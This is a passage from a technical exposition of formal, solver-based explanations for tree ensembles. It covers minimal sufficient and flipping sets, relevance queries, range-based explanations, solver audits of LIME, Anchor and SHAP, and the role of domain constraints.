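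If the set is sufficient, MARCO shrinks it to a minimal sufficient set and adds a clause that excludes every set containing it. If the set is insufficient, the features outside it form a minimal flipping set, and the new clause requires future sets to include at least one of them. For the heavier patient, write A, G, C and W for "the set includes a", and so on. One possible run is:

| Set tried | Sufficient? | Set found | Clause added |
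|---|---|---|---|
| {a, g, c, w} | Yes | Sufficient: {g, c, w} | (¬G ∨ ¬C ∨ ¬W) |
| {a, g, c} | Yes | Sufficient: {a, c} | (¬A ∨ ¬C) |
| {a, g, w} | No | Flipping: {c} | (C) |
| {g, c} | No | Flipping: {a, w} | (A ∨ W) |
| {c, w} | No | Flipping: {a, g} | (A ∨ G) |

The five clauses cannot all hold at once, so the list is complete. For larger models, a complete list may be impractical to compute. Suppose a forest has 20 trees, each tree votes Yes if its own yes-or-no feature is 1, and ties go to Yes. If all 20 features are 1, any ten of them form a minimal sufficient set, so there are 184,756 such sets.

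Often a user wants only one sufficient set, preferably a smallest one. The deletion algorithm doesn't always find a smallest set, as the set of three for the heavier patient shows. A better method uses duality and alternates between two solvers. The first finds a smallest set containing at least one feature from every flipping set found so far, and the second checks whether that set is sufficient. If it isn't, the counterexample yields a new flipping set, and the first solver runs again.

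For the heavier patient, the list starts empty, so the first proposal is to fix nothing. This fails and might yield the flipping set {c}. Fixing only c also fails and might yield {a, g}. The next proposal could be {c, g}, which fails because {a, w} is also a flipping set. The only pair that hits all three flipping sets is {a, c}, and it passes. It is a smallest sufficient set, because every sufficient set hits all the flipping sets and no single feature hits the three on the list.

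Solving one MaxSAT problem is enough to find a smallest flipping set. Sufficiency is a claim about all inputs, so finding a smallest sufficient set requires the loop, and the number of rounds can grow exponentially with the number of features.

### Necessary and relevant features

A user may care about one feature rather than a whole set. Marques-Silva calls a feature necessary if it occurs in every minimal sufficient set and relevant if it occurs in at least one. For the heavier patient, chest pain is necessary, while blocked arteries, circulation and weight are relevant but not necessary. For the lighter patient, blocked arteries and chest pain are necessary, and circulation and weight are irrelevant.

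A single query can determine whether a feature is necessary, meaning that every sufficient set contains it. We let that feature vary and keep all the others fixed. If the prediction can change, the feature is necessary. If it can't, the other features are sufficient without it, so they contain a minimal sufficient set that leaves it out.

Relevance comes closer to what people usually mean when they ask whether a feature matters. By duality, a relevant feature also occurs in at least one minimal flipping set. An irrelevant feature occurs in none, so if the prediction can change when it is freed along with other features, it can also change when only those others are freed. Two irrelevant features therefore can't change the prediction together, which single-feature checks can't guarantee.

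The single-feature query can't determine whether a feature is relevant. Freeing blocked arteries alone doesn't change the heavier patient's prediction, and freeing weight alone doesn't change the lighter patient's. Yet blocked arteries is relevant for the heavier patient, while weight is irrelevant for the lighter one. No other single SAT query on the model's formula works in general either. A SAT query looks for one assignment, whereas relevance requires a set of features with a certain effect on *all* inputs that match it. Problems of the form "there is a set such that for every input" are believed to be harder than SAT.

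Huang, Izza and Marques-Silva, in *Solving Explainability Queries with Quantification* (2023), give an algorithm for this problem and test it on random forests. They are concerned with sensitive features such as age and gender, and argue that an explanation containing one could breach rules on the use of AI. Their algorithm searches for a set *X* that is sufficient but is no longer sufficient once the target feature *t* is removed. Every minimal sufficient set inside such an *X* contains *t*, because one without *t* would make *X* without *t* sufficient. So *t* is relevant exactly when such a set exists. Testing a candidate takes two queries, while checking directly that it is minimal can take one for every feature.

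To find a suitable *X*, the algorithm keeps a second formula over sets of features, much as MARCO does, and requires every candidate to contain *t*. Each candidate has one of three outcomes:

- The candidate is insufficient. All its subsets are too, so a new clause requires later candidates to include at least one of the features it left out.
- The candidate is sufficient, even without *t*. Any larger set would also be sufficient without *t*, so a new clause requires later candidates to leave out at least one of its other features.
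- The candidate is sufficient, but not without *t*. The algorithm reports that *t* is relevant.

If no candidates remain, *t* is irrelevant. For example, when the algorithm tests weight for the lighter patient, the first candidate might contain all four features. This set is sufficient even without weight, because blocked arteries and chest pain are enough on their own, so the algorithm can add the clause (¬A ∨ ¬C), which rules out candidates containing both. The next candidate might be {g, c, w}, which is insufficient and adds (A), requiring blocked arteries. Then {a, g, w} is also insufficient and adds (C), requiring chest pain. No candidate satisfies all three clauses, so weight is irrelevant. For the heavier patient, the first round is the same, but {g, c, w} is sufficient and {g, c} is not, so weight is relevant.

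The alternative is to write the question as a quantified Boolean formula (QBF), in which variables can be labelled "there is" or "for all", and give it to a QBF solver. The formula must include two copies of the forest, one in which the prediction stays the same and one in which it changes. Huang and colleagues compared their algorithm with two such solvers, DepQBF and CAQE. For each data set, they ran up to 200 queries on randomly chosen features, with limits of 20 minutes per query and five hours in total.

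On nine small data sets, with forests of at most 30 trees, the new algorithm took at most 0.05 seconds per query on average. On one of these, a credit data set with 15 features, CAQE averaged 12 seconds when the feature was relevant and 37 seconds when it wasn't, even excluding two queries that timed out. On the easiest data sets, DepQBF was only a few hundredths of a second slower than the new algorithm.

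The gap was much wider on 18 data sets with forests of 100 trees. The new algorithm answered every query, while neither QBF solver got through more than 72 of the 200 for any data set. For four of these data sets, the new algorithm's averages were:

| Data set | Features | Queries answered "relevant" | Candidates tried (relevant / irrelevant) | Seconds (relevant / irrelevant) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
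| Thyroid | 21 | 26% | 33 / 75 | 1.0 / 1.0 |
| Handwritten digits | 16 | 99% | 18 / 70 | 1.6 / 1.5 |
| Chess endgames | 36 | 71% | 285 / 11,261 | 0.6 / 20.5 |
| Texture | 40 | 97% | 210 / 5,522 | 6.9 / 62.0 |

Proving that a feature is irrelevant usually takes longer, because the algorithm has to eliminate every candidate. Even so, the chess data produced only 11,261 candidates out of the 34 billion sets that contain a given feature, because the clauses exclude most sets, so the algorithm never has to test them.

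On half of the 18 data sets, the queried feature was relevant in at least 90% of queries. Relevance is therefore often weak evidence of importance, since nearly all the other features may be relevant too. A proof of irrelevance is more informative because it shows that the feature is in no minimal sufficient set for that instance.

### Ranges instead of exact values

In a large ensemble, the intervals between neighbouring thresholds can be very narrow, so a guarantee that fixes a numerical feature may cover only a small range of its values. A guarantee for people who are 1.82 m tall and weigh 90 kg is of little use to someone who is 1.81 m tall. In *Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles*, Izza and colleagues therefore replace the fixed values with wider ranges that still guarantee the prediction.

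In one example, a classifier predicts a high risk of disease for anyone aged at least 60 who weighs at least 80 kg. For a person aged 65 who weighs 85 kg, the minimal sufficient set for the high-risk prediction is age and weight. Widening the values as far as possible gives ages from 60 to 80 and weights from 80 to 150 kg, where 80 and 150 are the highest values the features can take. The result has the same form as an Anchor rule, but it holds without exceptions. Flipping sets can also have ranges, but narrower ones are more useful there, because knowing that an age below 60 flips the prediction is more helpful than knowing only that a change of age can flip it.

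An instance can have many range-based explanations, and Izza and colleagues look for the one that covers the most inputs. To measure coverage, they calculate the fraction of each feature's values that lies in its range and multiply these fractions. If ages run from 20 to 80 and weights from 50 to 150, the ranges above cover 1/3 × 7/10, or about 23% of the feature space. The fraction can also be the proportion of training examples whose value lies in the range.

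The two measures can rank explanations differently. For the heavier heart disease patient, {a, c} covers a quarter of the 16 cases and {g, c, w} covers an eighth. Suppose that in the training data 10% of patients have blocked arteries, 60% have poor circulation, 50% have chest pain and 50% weigh more than 75. Then {a, c} scores 5% and {g, c, w} scores 15%, so the larger set is the more general explanation by the second measure. These scores treat the features as independent, so if heavy patients tend to have poor circulation, the true share of patients that {g, c, w} covers will be higher than 15%.

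The search resembles the one for a smallest sufficient set. A MaxSAT solver finds the ranges with the greatest coverage, and a second solver looks for a counterexample within them. Coverage is a product, so the MaxSAT solver uses logarithms to turn it into a sum. Each counterexample adds a clause that requires at least one range to exclude it. When the second solver finds no counterexample, the current ranges form an explanation, and no other explanation has greater coverage.

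For example, the majority-vote iris forest classifies a flower with sepal length 6.0, sepal width 3.5, petal length 1.4 and petal width 0.2 as Setosa. The first proposal allows all values of every feature. Suppose the solver returns the same measurements except for a petal width of 0.8, which the forest classifies as Versicolor. The range for petal width must include 0.2 and exclude the interval from 0.75 to 1.55, so it can only be "at most 0.75". The next proposal uses this range and leaves the other features free. It passes because Trees 2 and 3 both vote Setosa for any such flower. If petal widths run from 0 to 3, the explanation covers a quarter of the feature space.

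Ranges give the solver far more possibilities to consider. If a feature has 100 thresholds and the instance lies in the middle interval, there are 51 choices for each end of the range, or 2,601 ranges for that one feature. Izza and colleagues therefore also encode the lower and upper ends separately, so that excluding a counterexample takes much less computation. Their experiments show that the method can find a most general explanation in practice, although the number of rounds can grow exponentially with the number of features and intervals.

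## Solver checks of LIME, Anchor and SHAP

LIME, Anchor and SHAP draw their conclusions from samples, so none of them can prove that a set of features determines a prediction. People often read their explanations as claims of this kind, and a solver can check each claim with one query. For boosted trees, such checks found counterexamples to most LIME and Anchor explanations. SHAP has caused a longer dispute, because it gives scores and researchers disagree about what a score should mean.

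### An audit of LIME and Anchor

Ignatiev and colleagues ran the first such check in 2019, in the paper that introduced the SMT encoding of boosted trees. They trained XGBoost models on five data sets, with 50 trees per class and a depth of 3. LIME and Anchor then explained the prediction for every distinct instance in the data, and the solver sorted the explanations into three groups:

- **Too optimistic:** the features are not sufficient, and the solver returns a counterexample.
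- **Too pessimistic:** the features are sufficient, but at least one of them is unnecessary.
- **Correct:** the features form a minimal sufficient set.

Each Anchor rule names a set of features, whereas LIME scores features and the user chooses how many it returns. Ignatiev and colleagues set this number to the size of a minimal sufficient set that the solver had already found for the same instance. LIME was therefore given a suitable size, while Anchor selected its features without this information.

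| Data set | Instances | LIME: optimistic | LIME: pessimistic | LIME: correct | Anchor: optimistic | Anchor: pessimistic | Anchor: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 5,579 | 61.3% | 7.9% | 30.8% | 80.5% | 1.6% | 17.9% |
| Lending | 4,414 | 24.0% | 0.4% | 75.6% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 97.0% |
| Recidivism | 3,696 | 94.1% | 4.6% | 1.3% | 99.4% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| COMPAS | 778 | 71.9% | 20.6% | 7.5% | 84.4% | 1.7% | 13.9% |
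| German Credit | 1,000 | 85.3% | 14.6% | 0.1% | 99.7% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

Anchor was too optimistic for more than 99% of instances on two data sets and more than 80% on two others. LIME was too optimistic less often on all four, although this may be partly because it was given the explanation size. LIME still produced pessimistic explanations at that size. This can happen because an instance can have minimal sufficient sets of different sizes, so a set as large as one of them can be sufficient and still contain an unnecessary feature.

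Many of Anchor's rules failed because they were too short. On the German Credit data, the rules averaged 2.2 features, but the solver found no sufficient set with fewer than three, and the smallest sets averaged 6.3. On the lending data, the minimal sufficient sets averaged 1.4 features and Anchor's rules averaged 1.3. Both tools do well when one or two features determine most predictions.

The solver treated every combination of feature values as a possible input, including combinations that no real person has. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (Marques-Silva, 2023) acknowledges this objection and notes that later checks gave less negative results on average when they accounted for inferred background knowledge. It also reports that SHAP did about as badly as Anchor when researchers treated SHAP's output as a set of features.

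### The pit viper and the toad

One of the audit's counterexamples was a real animal in the data. The seven-tree zoo model classifies a pit viper as a reptile. Anchor's explanation has four conditions: no hair, no milk, no fins, and a condition about teeth that the paper states in opposite ways in two places. The model never tests hair or teeth, so of these four features, only milk and fins can affect the prediction.

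A toad satisfies Anchor's rule too, but the model classifies it as an amphibian. Only two scores differ between the animals:

| Class | Feature tested | Pit viper | Toad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reptile | Venomous | Yes: 0.0290 | No: −0.0445 |
| Amphibian | Tail | Yes: −0.0547 | No: 0.0079 |

The other five classes score between −0.0552 and −0.0537 for both animals, so they never win.

Ignatiev and colleagues also used the solver to repair such explanations. They ran the deletion algorithm, trying to free the features outside the explanation first and then the ones inside it. This order tends to preserve the original explanation, but it doesn't guarantee the fewest possible changes, which would be a much harder problem.

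For the pit viper, the repaired explanation is no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail. It keeps two of Anchor's four conditions. It omits venom, even though that is the only feature the reptile tree tests. Without venom, the reptile score drops to −0.0445, but the six conditions keep every other class's score below −0.053. Replacing the tail with venom gives another minimal sufficient set, because a venomous animal scores 0.0290 as a reptile and no animal scores more than 0.0079 as an amphibian.

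Refinement is for explanations that are too pessimistic. It runs the deletion algorithm on the features in the explanation and leaves all others free from the start, which takes fewer queries than starting from the whole instance.

### Counting the exceptions

A single counterexample shows that a rule has exceptions, but not how many. For the pit viper rule, we can count the exceptions by hand. With milk and fins fixed, the model's five other tests have 32 possible combinations of results, and the model predicts reptile for only three of them. If every combination were equally common, the rule would be wrong about 91% of the time.

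Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues, in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, automated this kind of count. They wrote the model, the rule and the set of allowed inputs as clauses, and computed

$$\frac{\text{number of allowed inputs that satisfy the rule and get the instance's prediction}}{\text{number of allowed inputs that satisfy the rule}}$$

with ApproxMC3, an approximate model counter. Its settings guaranteed that each count was within a factor of 1.8 of the true number with a probability of at least 80%. In practice the counter is far more accurate, with an observed error of about 4% in earlier studies.

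Narodytska and colleagues trained a binarized neural network, whose weights and activations are all 1 or −1, on each of the adult, lending and recidivism data sets. They did not test tree ensembles. They counted first over all inputs and then only over inputs close to the instance. Simple random sampling would have been enough for the first count, but it does not work when the formula further constrains the inputs. Anchor's rules were fairly accurate on some data sets and rather inaccurate on others.

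The method works for any model that can be encoded as clauses, including the forests discussed here. The count gives every allowed input the same weight, while Anchor weights inputs by how likely its sampling procedure is to draw them. A rule can therefore score poorly in the count and still meet Anchor's own standard.

### An irrelevant feature with the top SHAP score

SHAP scores depend on changes in the classifier's average output rather than on sufficient sets, so the two approaches can identify different features as important.

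Marques-Silva's 2023 paper gives a small example of a classifier with four binary features. It predicts 1 if feature 4 is 1 and exactly two of the first three features are 1, and 0 otherwise. For the instance (1, 1, 1, 1), the prediction is 0 because the first three features are all 1. Fixing those three at 1 guarantees this prediction whatever the value of feature 4, and freeing any one of them lets the prediction change. The only minimal sufficient set is therefore {1, 2, 3}, and feature 4 is irrelevant.

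To find feature 4's SHAP score, we treat all 16 inputs as equally likely and compare the average output before and after learning that feature 4 is 1.

| How many of features 1–3 are already known | Average with feature 4 unknown | Average with feature 4 known | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

SHAP averages over every order of learning the features, and feature 4 is equally likely to come after none, one, two or three of the others. Its score is therefore the average of the four changes, which is 11/64 (about 0.17). The other features each score −23/192 (about −0.12). Feature 4 is irrelevant, yet it has the largest score, both as a signed value and in absolute value.

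Feature 4's score would stay above zero even if the inputs were weighted unequally. As long as the features are independent and feature 4 is sometimes 0, learning that it is 1 raises the average.

SHAP can also give a relevant feature a score of zero. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example using a regression tree with two binary features. If feature 1 is 1, the output is 1. If feature 1 is 0, the output is −0.5 when feature 2 is 0 and 1.5 when feature 2 is 1. For the input (1, 1), feature 1 alone guarantees the output of 1, so feature 2 is irrelevant. But SHAP gives feature 1 a score of 0 and feature 2 a score of 0.25. Fixing feature 1 first raises the average output from 0.75 to 1, while fixing it after feature 2 lowers the average from 1.25 to 1, and the two changes cancel out.

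With other leaf values, feature 2 can have any score while feature 1's score stays at zero. Létoffé and colleagues also construct continuous functions with the same scores, so sudden jumps in the output aren't the cause.

### How common the disagreements are

Huang and Marques-Silva compared SHAP scores with relevance for all 65,536 functions that take four yes-or-no features and give a yes-or-no output. Marques-Silva (2026), in *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, gives the totals:

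| What happens for at least one instance | Share of functions |
|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero score | 99.67% |
| An irrelevant feature outscores a relevant one, ignoring signs | 61.72% |
| A relevant feature scores zero | 11.90% |
| An irrelevant feature has the largest score of all, ignoring signs | 1.90% |

These percentages are higher than the same results counted by instance, because a function is included if even one of its 16 instances is bad. Of the million or so instances, an irrelevant feature outscores a relevant one in at most about 10%, and an irrelevant feature has the largest score in 0.16%, as in the example above. The count also gives every possible function equal weight, so it doesn't measure how often the problem occurs in trained ensembles.

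A non-zero score for an irrelevant feature is often harmless. For the heart disease patient who weighs 70, the two relevant features, chest pain and blocked arteries, have by far the largest scores, so the top of the ranking is correct.

### Scores based on sufficiency

In *Trustable Explainable AI*, Marques-Silva attributes the problem to the quantity that SHAP divides among the features, not to Shapley values themselves. One partial fix replaces the model's output with 1 if the prediction matches the instance's and 0 otherwise. This gives the irrelevant feature in the regression tree a score of zero, but in the four-feature classifier it only reverses the sign of every score.

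The full replacement removes averages altogether. Write

$$v(S)=\begin{cases}1&\text{if fixing the features in }S\text{ guarantees the prediction}\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

and apply the usual Shapley formula. Suppose we fix the features one at a time in a random order. A feature's score is then the probability that fixing it is the step that makes the set sufficient. An irrelevant feature never does this, so it always scores zero, and a relevant feature always scores more than zero. In the four-feature classifier, the first three features score 1/3 each and feature 4 scores 0.

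For the two heart disease patients, the scores compare as follows.

| Feature | Weight 70: SHAP | Weight 70: sufficiency | Weight 80: SHAP | Weight 80: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest pain | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| Blocked arteries | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Circulation | 0.03 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Weight | −0.06 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.08 |

The two methods rank the features identically for the heavier patient. For the lighter patient, both methods put the same two features at the top, but those two have equal sufficiency scores because the guarantee requires both.

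nuSHAP, which Marques-Silva still describes as a prototype, estimates the sufficiency scores from random orders of the features. In the experiments, each estimate was within 0.0015 of the true score with a probability of at least 98.5%. nuSHAP accepts a set of features as sufficient if every sampled input that matches the instance on those features gets the same prediction. It doesn't check sufficiency with a solver, because that could take a very large number of queries. The scores therefore describe the sample rather than the model. When there are many features, few sampled inputs may match the instance on even three or four of them, so a set can pass because it was tested on very few inputs.

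Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP's feature rankings with SHAP's on 11 data sets, using the same samples for both. They scored the similarity of the top five features from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical rankings), with most of the weight on the top three. The average score was 0.84 for a single decision tree on the iris data, between 0.05 and 0.17 for boosted trees on three data sets, and 0 for a neural network that classifies handwritten digits. Ignoring the signs of the SHAP scores raised the boosted-tree averages to between 0.08 and 0.43.

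Létoffé and colleagues conclude that there is essentially no correlation between the tools, which overstates the result for the single trees. Low overlap shows only that the tools measure different things, and it is evidence against SHAP only if sufficiency is the right standard.

**Scores from minimal sets.** Marques-Silva also points to *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (Biradar and colleagues, 2024), which combines an instance's minimal sufficient sets into feature scores. A simple method is to give each set one point and divide it equally among the set's features. The heavier patient's sets are {arteries, chest pain} and {circulation, chest pain, weight}, so chest pain gets 1/2 + 1/3 of a point, arteries 1/2, and circulation and weight 1/3 each. Computing these scores requires all the minimal sets, which can be impractical to list for a large model.

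In *MUC-driven Feature Importance Measurement and Adversarial Analysis for Random Forest*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2022) fix all of an instance's features, require a different prediction, and use an SMT solver to find one minimal unsatisfiable core. The features in the core are the explanation. To score features for the whole model, they choose a class and give each set of features a value. Each instance whose core contains the set adds 1 to that value if it belongs to the class and subtracts 1 if it doesn't. They then use the Shapley formula to turn these values into feature scores.

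Ma and colleagues use one core per instance for speed and acknowledge that it isn't unique. For the heavier patient, the solver could return either of the two minimal sets, and only one of them would give blocked arteries credit for this patient. A different solver could therefore produce different scores for the same forest.

### What Anchor and SHAP promise

Marques-Silva is an author of the 2019 audit, the counting study and the critique of SHAP. Anyone can check the counterexamples independently by running the classifier on them or redoing the arithmetic. The choice of sufficiency as the standard is easier to dispute, because neither tool's formal definition uses it.

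Anchor requires only that a rule hold, with high probability, for about 95% of the inputs it samples. *MAnchors* (2025), which presents a faster version of Anchor, states the same requirement and adds that the rule should cover as many inputs as possible.

*Nothing Else Matters* (2016), by Anchor's creators, points out that a rule can always reach perfect precision by becoming so specific that only the instance itself satisfies it, which makes it useless. Its method therefore accepts some exceptions and looks for the shortest rule with high precision. In the audit, guaranteed rules for the German Credit model would have needed about six conditions on average instead of two, and each extra condition reduces the number of applicants a rule covers.

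A 99.7% failure rate in the audit doesn't prove that Anchor ever missed its target, because a counterexample refutes only the claim that an explanation's features are sufficient to guarantee the prediction.

The critics can reply that Anchor's creators make the claim in words, since they describe an anchor as a rule for which "changes to the rest of the feature values of the instance do not matter". Marques-Silva quotes this sentence as the reason for testing sufficiency. The title *Nothing Else Matters* suggests the same reading. The counterexamples refute that description and matter to any user who relied on it.

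A similar defence applies to SHAP. The four-feature classifier predicts 1 only when feature 4 is 1, so learning that feature 4 is 1 doubles the average output when nothing else is known. The score of 0.17 correctly measures that average effect. It doesn't imply that feature 4 helps guarantee the prediction for (1, 1, 1, 1), or that changing feature 4 would alter the prediction.

The disagreement is over what "no influence" means. One of the axioms behind Shapley values gives a score of zero to any feature without influence, which mathematically means a feature that never changes the average output, whatever else is known. Feature 4 sometimes changes that average, so SHAP doesn't break its own axiom. The critics apply the term to a single prediction, and by that meaning feature 4 has no influence and should score zero. They can cite a 2010 paper by Štrumbelj and Kononenko that SHAP builds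 on, because it describes the axiom in words as being about influence "on the prediction".

The axiom requires a score of zero for any feature without influence, but a feature with influence can also score zero, as feature 1 does in the regression tree.

Létoffé and colleagues argue that popularity can't establish rigour, though some users defend SHAP by its record. As an example of this defence, they quote a recent paper, according to which SHAP has contributed to significant discoveries in science, engineering and business, and the original article has more than 34,000 citations. They call for a reassessment of the most significant conclusions drawn with SHAP. The number of citations is weak evidence, but a discovery that researchers later confirmed by experiment doesn't depend on the SHAP score that suggested it. Reassessment is therefore most needed where the score was the only evidence.

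### Which uses survive

SHAP scores can still summarize average effects, provided the reader knows which inputs the average covers. They can also help developers decide what to investigate. If a patient's hospital number gets a high score in a model that predicts disease, the developers should find out why, whether or not the number is relevant to that prediction. An Anchor rule still reasonably describes what the model usually does, as long as it is reported with its precision and the distribution used to estimate that precision.

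Anchor and SHAP can give a first guess at which features occur in many minimal sufficient sets. *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* (2020) listed all the minimal sets for each instance and ranked the features by how often they appeared. It then checked how many of the features chosen by Anchor or SHAP were near the top of that ranking. Both tools did well in most cases, but in more than 2,000 instances Anchor's rule contained none of the most common features. The tests used linear classifiers, which are much simpler than tree ensembles.

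A solver can check and repair a heuristic explanation from LIME, Anchor or SHAP. In the 2019 audit, repairing an explanation took less than half a second on average for four of the data sets and about eight seconds for German Credit.

LIME, Anchor and SHAP explanations are not reliable enough for uses that depend on a guarantee. A bank can't tell an applicant that the two features with the highest scores settled the decision, because other values of the remaining features might have reversed it. The bank also can't infer from a high score that changing the feature would change the outcome, or from a score of zero for race or gender that the model ignored it. Each of these claims is about particular inputs, and a solver can test it directly with a fixed-and-free or two-copy query.

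## What a result says about real cases

When a solver finds no counterexample, it proves a statement about one trained model and the inputs that the encoding allows. Users usually want to know about patients, borrowers or flowers, and some conclusions about these need evidence that querying the model cannot provide.

### The model and the world

The heart disease forest predicts Yes for every patient with blocked arteries and chest pain. Chest pain is a symptom of heart disease, so this result doesn't mean that it causes the disease. If a painkiller removed the chest pain of the patient who weighs 70, the forest would predict No, but the patient's arteries would still be blocked. The proof also doesn't show that the prediction is right. The COMPAS forest in the earlier fairness checks was 58.8% accurate, and a proof about it is as valid as one about a forest that makes no mistakes.

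A proof about one model may not hold for another model of the same task. For a Setosa flower with petals 1.4 cm long and 0.2 cm wide, petal length alone guarantees the boosted-tree iris model's prediction, and petal width is irrelevant. In the majority-vote iris forest, the reverse is true. Both results are correct. Setosa petals are short and narrow, so either measurement is enough to recognise them, and a model that uses one gains little from the other.

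Retraining a random forest can change the results even with the same algorithm and data, because training involves random draws. *Don't Explain Noise* (2022) finds that the robustness of counterfactuals to this randomness varies between data sets. Users therefore need to rerun their queries after retraining a model.

Because correlated features can stand in for one another, a model can ignore a variable that affects the real outcome. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, studied this with gene activity measurements from leukaemia patients. They simulated a drug response that depended only on 40 genes, picked at random from 1,000, plus noise. They then trained a sparse linear model, which tends to pick only a few features from each correlated group, and ranked the genes with two versions of SHAP. The first varies the unknown features independently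 of the known ones, so a gene that the model doesn't use scores zero. The second follows the correlations in the data, so an unused gene can share the credit given to a correlated gene that the model does use. The second version found more of the 40 genes that affected the response.

On loan data, the version of SHAP that Chen and colleagues call "true to the model" was more useful than the one they call "true to the data". They simulated applicants who changed their features in order of SHAP score, and the predicted risk of default fell much further when the scores came from the "true to the model" version.

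Solver results describe how the model behaves. They can show a loan applicant how a change would affect the output of the bank's model, but a proof that a model's output does not depend on a gene is not evidence that the gene itself has no effect.

### Inputs that cannot occur

The solver can return any combination of values that the clauses allow, including impossible ones such as an unmarried husband or a student who took a course without its prerequisite. An impossible counterexample correctly refutes a claim about the model, but no real person will match it. Impossible inputs also make explanations longer, because a sufficient set has to include enough features to rule them out.

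Domain constraints are extra clauses that rule out these combinations. If *C(x)* stands for the constraints, the basic query becomes

$$\text{Model}(x)\;\wedge\;C(x)\;\wedge\;\bigwedge_{i\in X}(x_i=v_i)\;\wedge\;\text{class}(x)\neq j$$

Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, justify this by treating the classifier as undefined on impossible inputs. They prove that adding constraints this way never lengthens the shortest explanation. Assigning every impossible input to the other class can lengthen it, because each impossible input then becomes a counterexample.

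Gorji and Rubin compared these approaches on a decision tree that predicts recovery from head injury, trained on data from 6,945 patients. The constraints are the exactly-one conditions for categories such as age group. For one patient, the results were:

| Explanation | Conditions |
|---|---|
| The patient's path through the tree | 5 |
| Sufficient set without constraints | 4 |
| Shortest sufficient set with constraints | 3 |
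| Sufficient set if impossible inputs count as the other class | One for every category variable |

The set of three requires the patient to be in the first of seven age groups, while the set of four only excludes the sixth and seventh. The shorter explanation therefore covers fewer patients. Gorji and Rubin's method returns both, and the user chooses between them.

### Where constraints come from

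Some constraints follow from feature types, like the ordering clauses for thresholds and the exactly-one condition for categories. Others come from experts. *Theories*, a documentation page for PyXAI, a Python library that explains tree models, lists both sources. Gorji and Rubin's examples of expert knowledge include course prerequisites and pairs of drugs that doctors never prescribe together.

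A program can also mine constraints from data. In *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) drop the class column and treat one value of a feature as the class to predict. A MaxSAT solver then lists short if-then rules for that value that have no exceptions in the training data, such as "if relationship is husband, then status is married". The program repeats this for every value of every feature. Each rule is a single clause, so it can be added directly to the query.

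Yu and colleagues tested the method on 62 versions of 24 data sets. For boosted trees with 25 trees per class, the average sizes of the smallest sets on four data sets were:

| Data set | Sufficient set, no rules | Sufficient set, with rules | Flipping set, no rules | Flipping set, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 5.02 | 2.84 | 1.10 | 2.13 |
| COMPAS | 3.91 | 3.09 | 1.06 | 1.15 |
| Lending | 1.99 | 1.80 | 1.00 | 2.04 |
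| Recidivism | 6.04 | 4.04 | 1.17 | 1.67 |

Sufficient sets shrink and flipping sets grow because there are fewer counterexamples for the solver to find. Without the rules, changing one feature was always enough to flip the prediction on the lending data, but with them it took two on average. Many of the single-feature changes must therefore have produced combinations that the rules forbid.

The rules also made more of the heuristic explanations sufficient. For boosted trees, the share that were sufficient rose from 38% to 61% for LIME, from 73% to 94% for SHAP and from 14% to 73% for Anchor. Yu and colleagues counted every feature whose score supported the prediction as part of a LIME or SHAP explanation, so these explanations could be much larger than the ones in the 2019 audit.

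Audemard, Coste-Marquis and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Association Rules for Better Predictions and Better Explanations*, mined exception-free rules for random forests and single trees. Explanations became up to 96% shorter, depending on the number of rules. Some of the mined rules predict the class, and the method changes the forest to obey them, so the resulting explanations are about the modified forest.

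### When a constraint is wrong

Suppose none of the patients in a hospital's data have both chest pain and clear arteries. A mining program could then produce the rule "chest pain implies blocked arteries", which adds the clause (¬c ∨ a) to the heart disease formula. For the patient who weighs 70, chest pain alone then passes as a sufficient set, and blocked arteries becomes irrelevant. But people with clear arteries can have chest pain, for example from a strained muscle. The forest predicts No for one such patient, (0, 0, 1, 70), and the rule prevents the solver from finding this real counterexample.

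A wrong constraint can make an insufficient set of features pass the check, though it can never make a sufficient set fail. Some of the counterexamples that the rules removed may have been possible in real cases, so the improvement in the figures for LIME, SHAP and Anchor may be overstated.

Yu and colleagues' rules were about 99% accurate on data not used to mine them, but there were around 2,000 rules per data set. If 0.9% of new records break each rule, the average new record breaks about 18 of them, although a few unusual records may account for most of the violations. Results are especially misleading for an instance that breaks a rule, since the solver may find no counterexample only because no allowed input matches the fixed features, so users should first check that the instance satisfies the constraints.

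Expert knowledge can be wrong too. Gorji and Rubin give the example of the rule that anyone who is pregnant is a woman, which would exclude a pregnant transgender man whose record lists him as male.

One safeguard is to identify the rules that an explanation depends on. Yu and colleagues remove the rules one at a time, repeat the query, and restore a rule only if the explanation is no longer sufficient without it. An expert then has to review only the remaining rules. In the heart disease example, the procedure would return the rule about chest pain, and a doctor would reject it.

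Users can also start without constraints. A set that passes this check is sufficient under any constraints, and the result covers even impossible records created by data-entry errors. If the check fails, the user can look at the counterexample and add a constraint only if its combination of values is impossible.

Even correct constraints can produce misleading explanations. Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, show that a sufficient set can consist of a feature the model never uses. Suppose a model rejects every applicant who hasn't taken a course in AI, and probability is a prerequisite for that course. For an applicant who took neither, "did not take probability" is enough to guarantee rejection, although the model doesn't use probability. Cooper and Amgoud discard an explanation if another one covers all the same possible inputs and more.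 "Did not take AI" also covers applicants who took only probability, so it replaces the other explanation. Checking for such a replacement is harder than answering an ordinary query because it combines "for every" and "there is" conditions, as testing relevance does.

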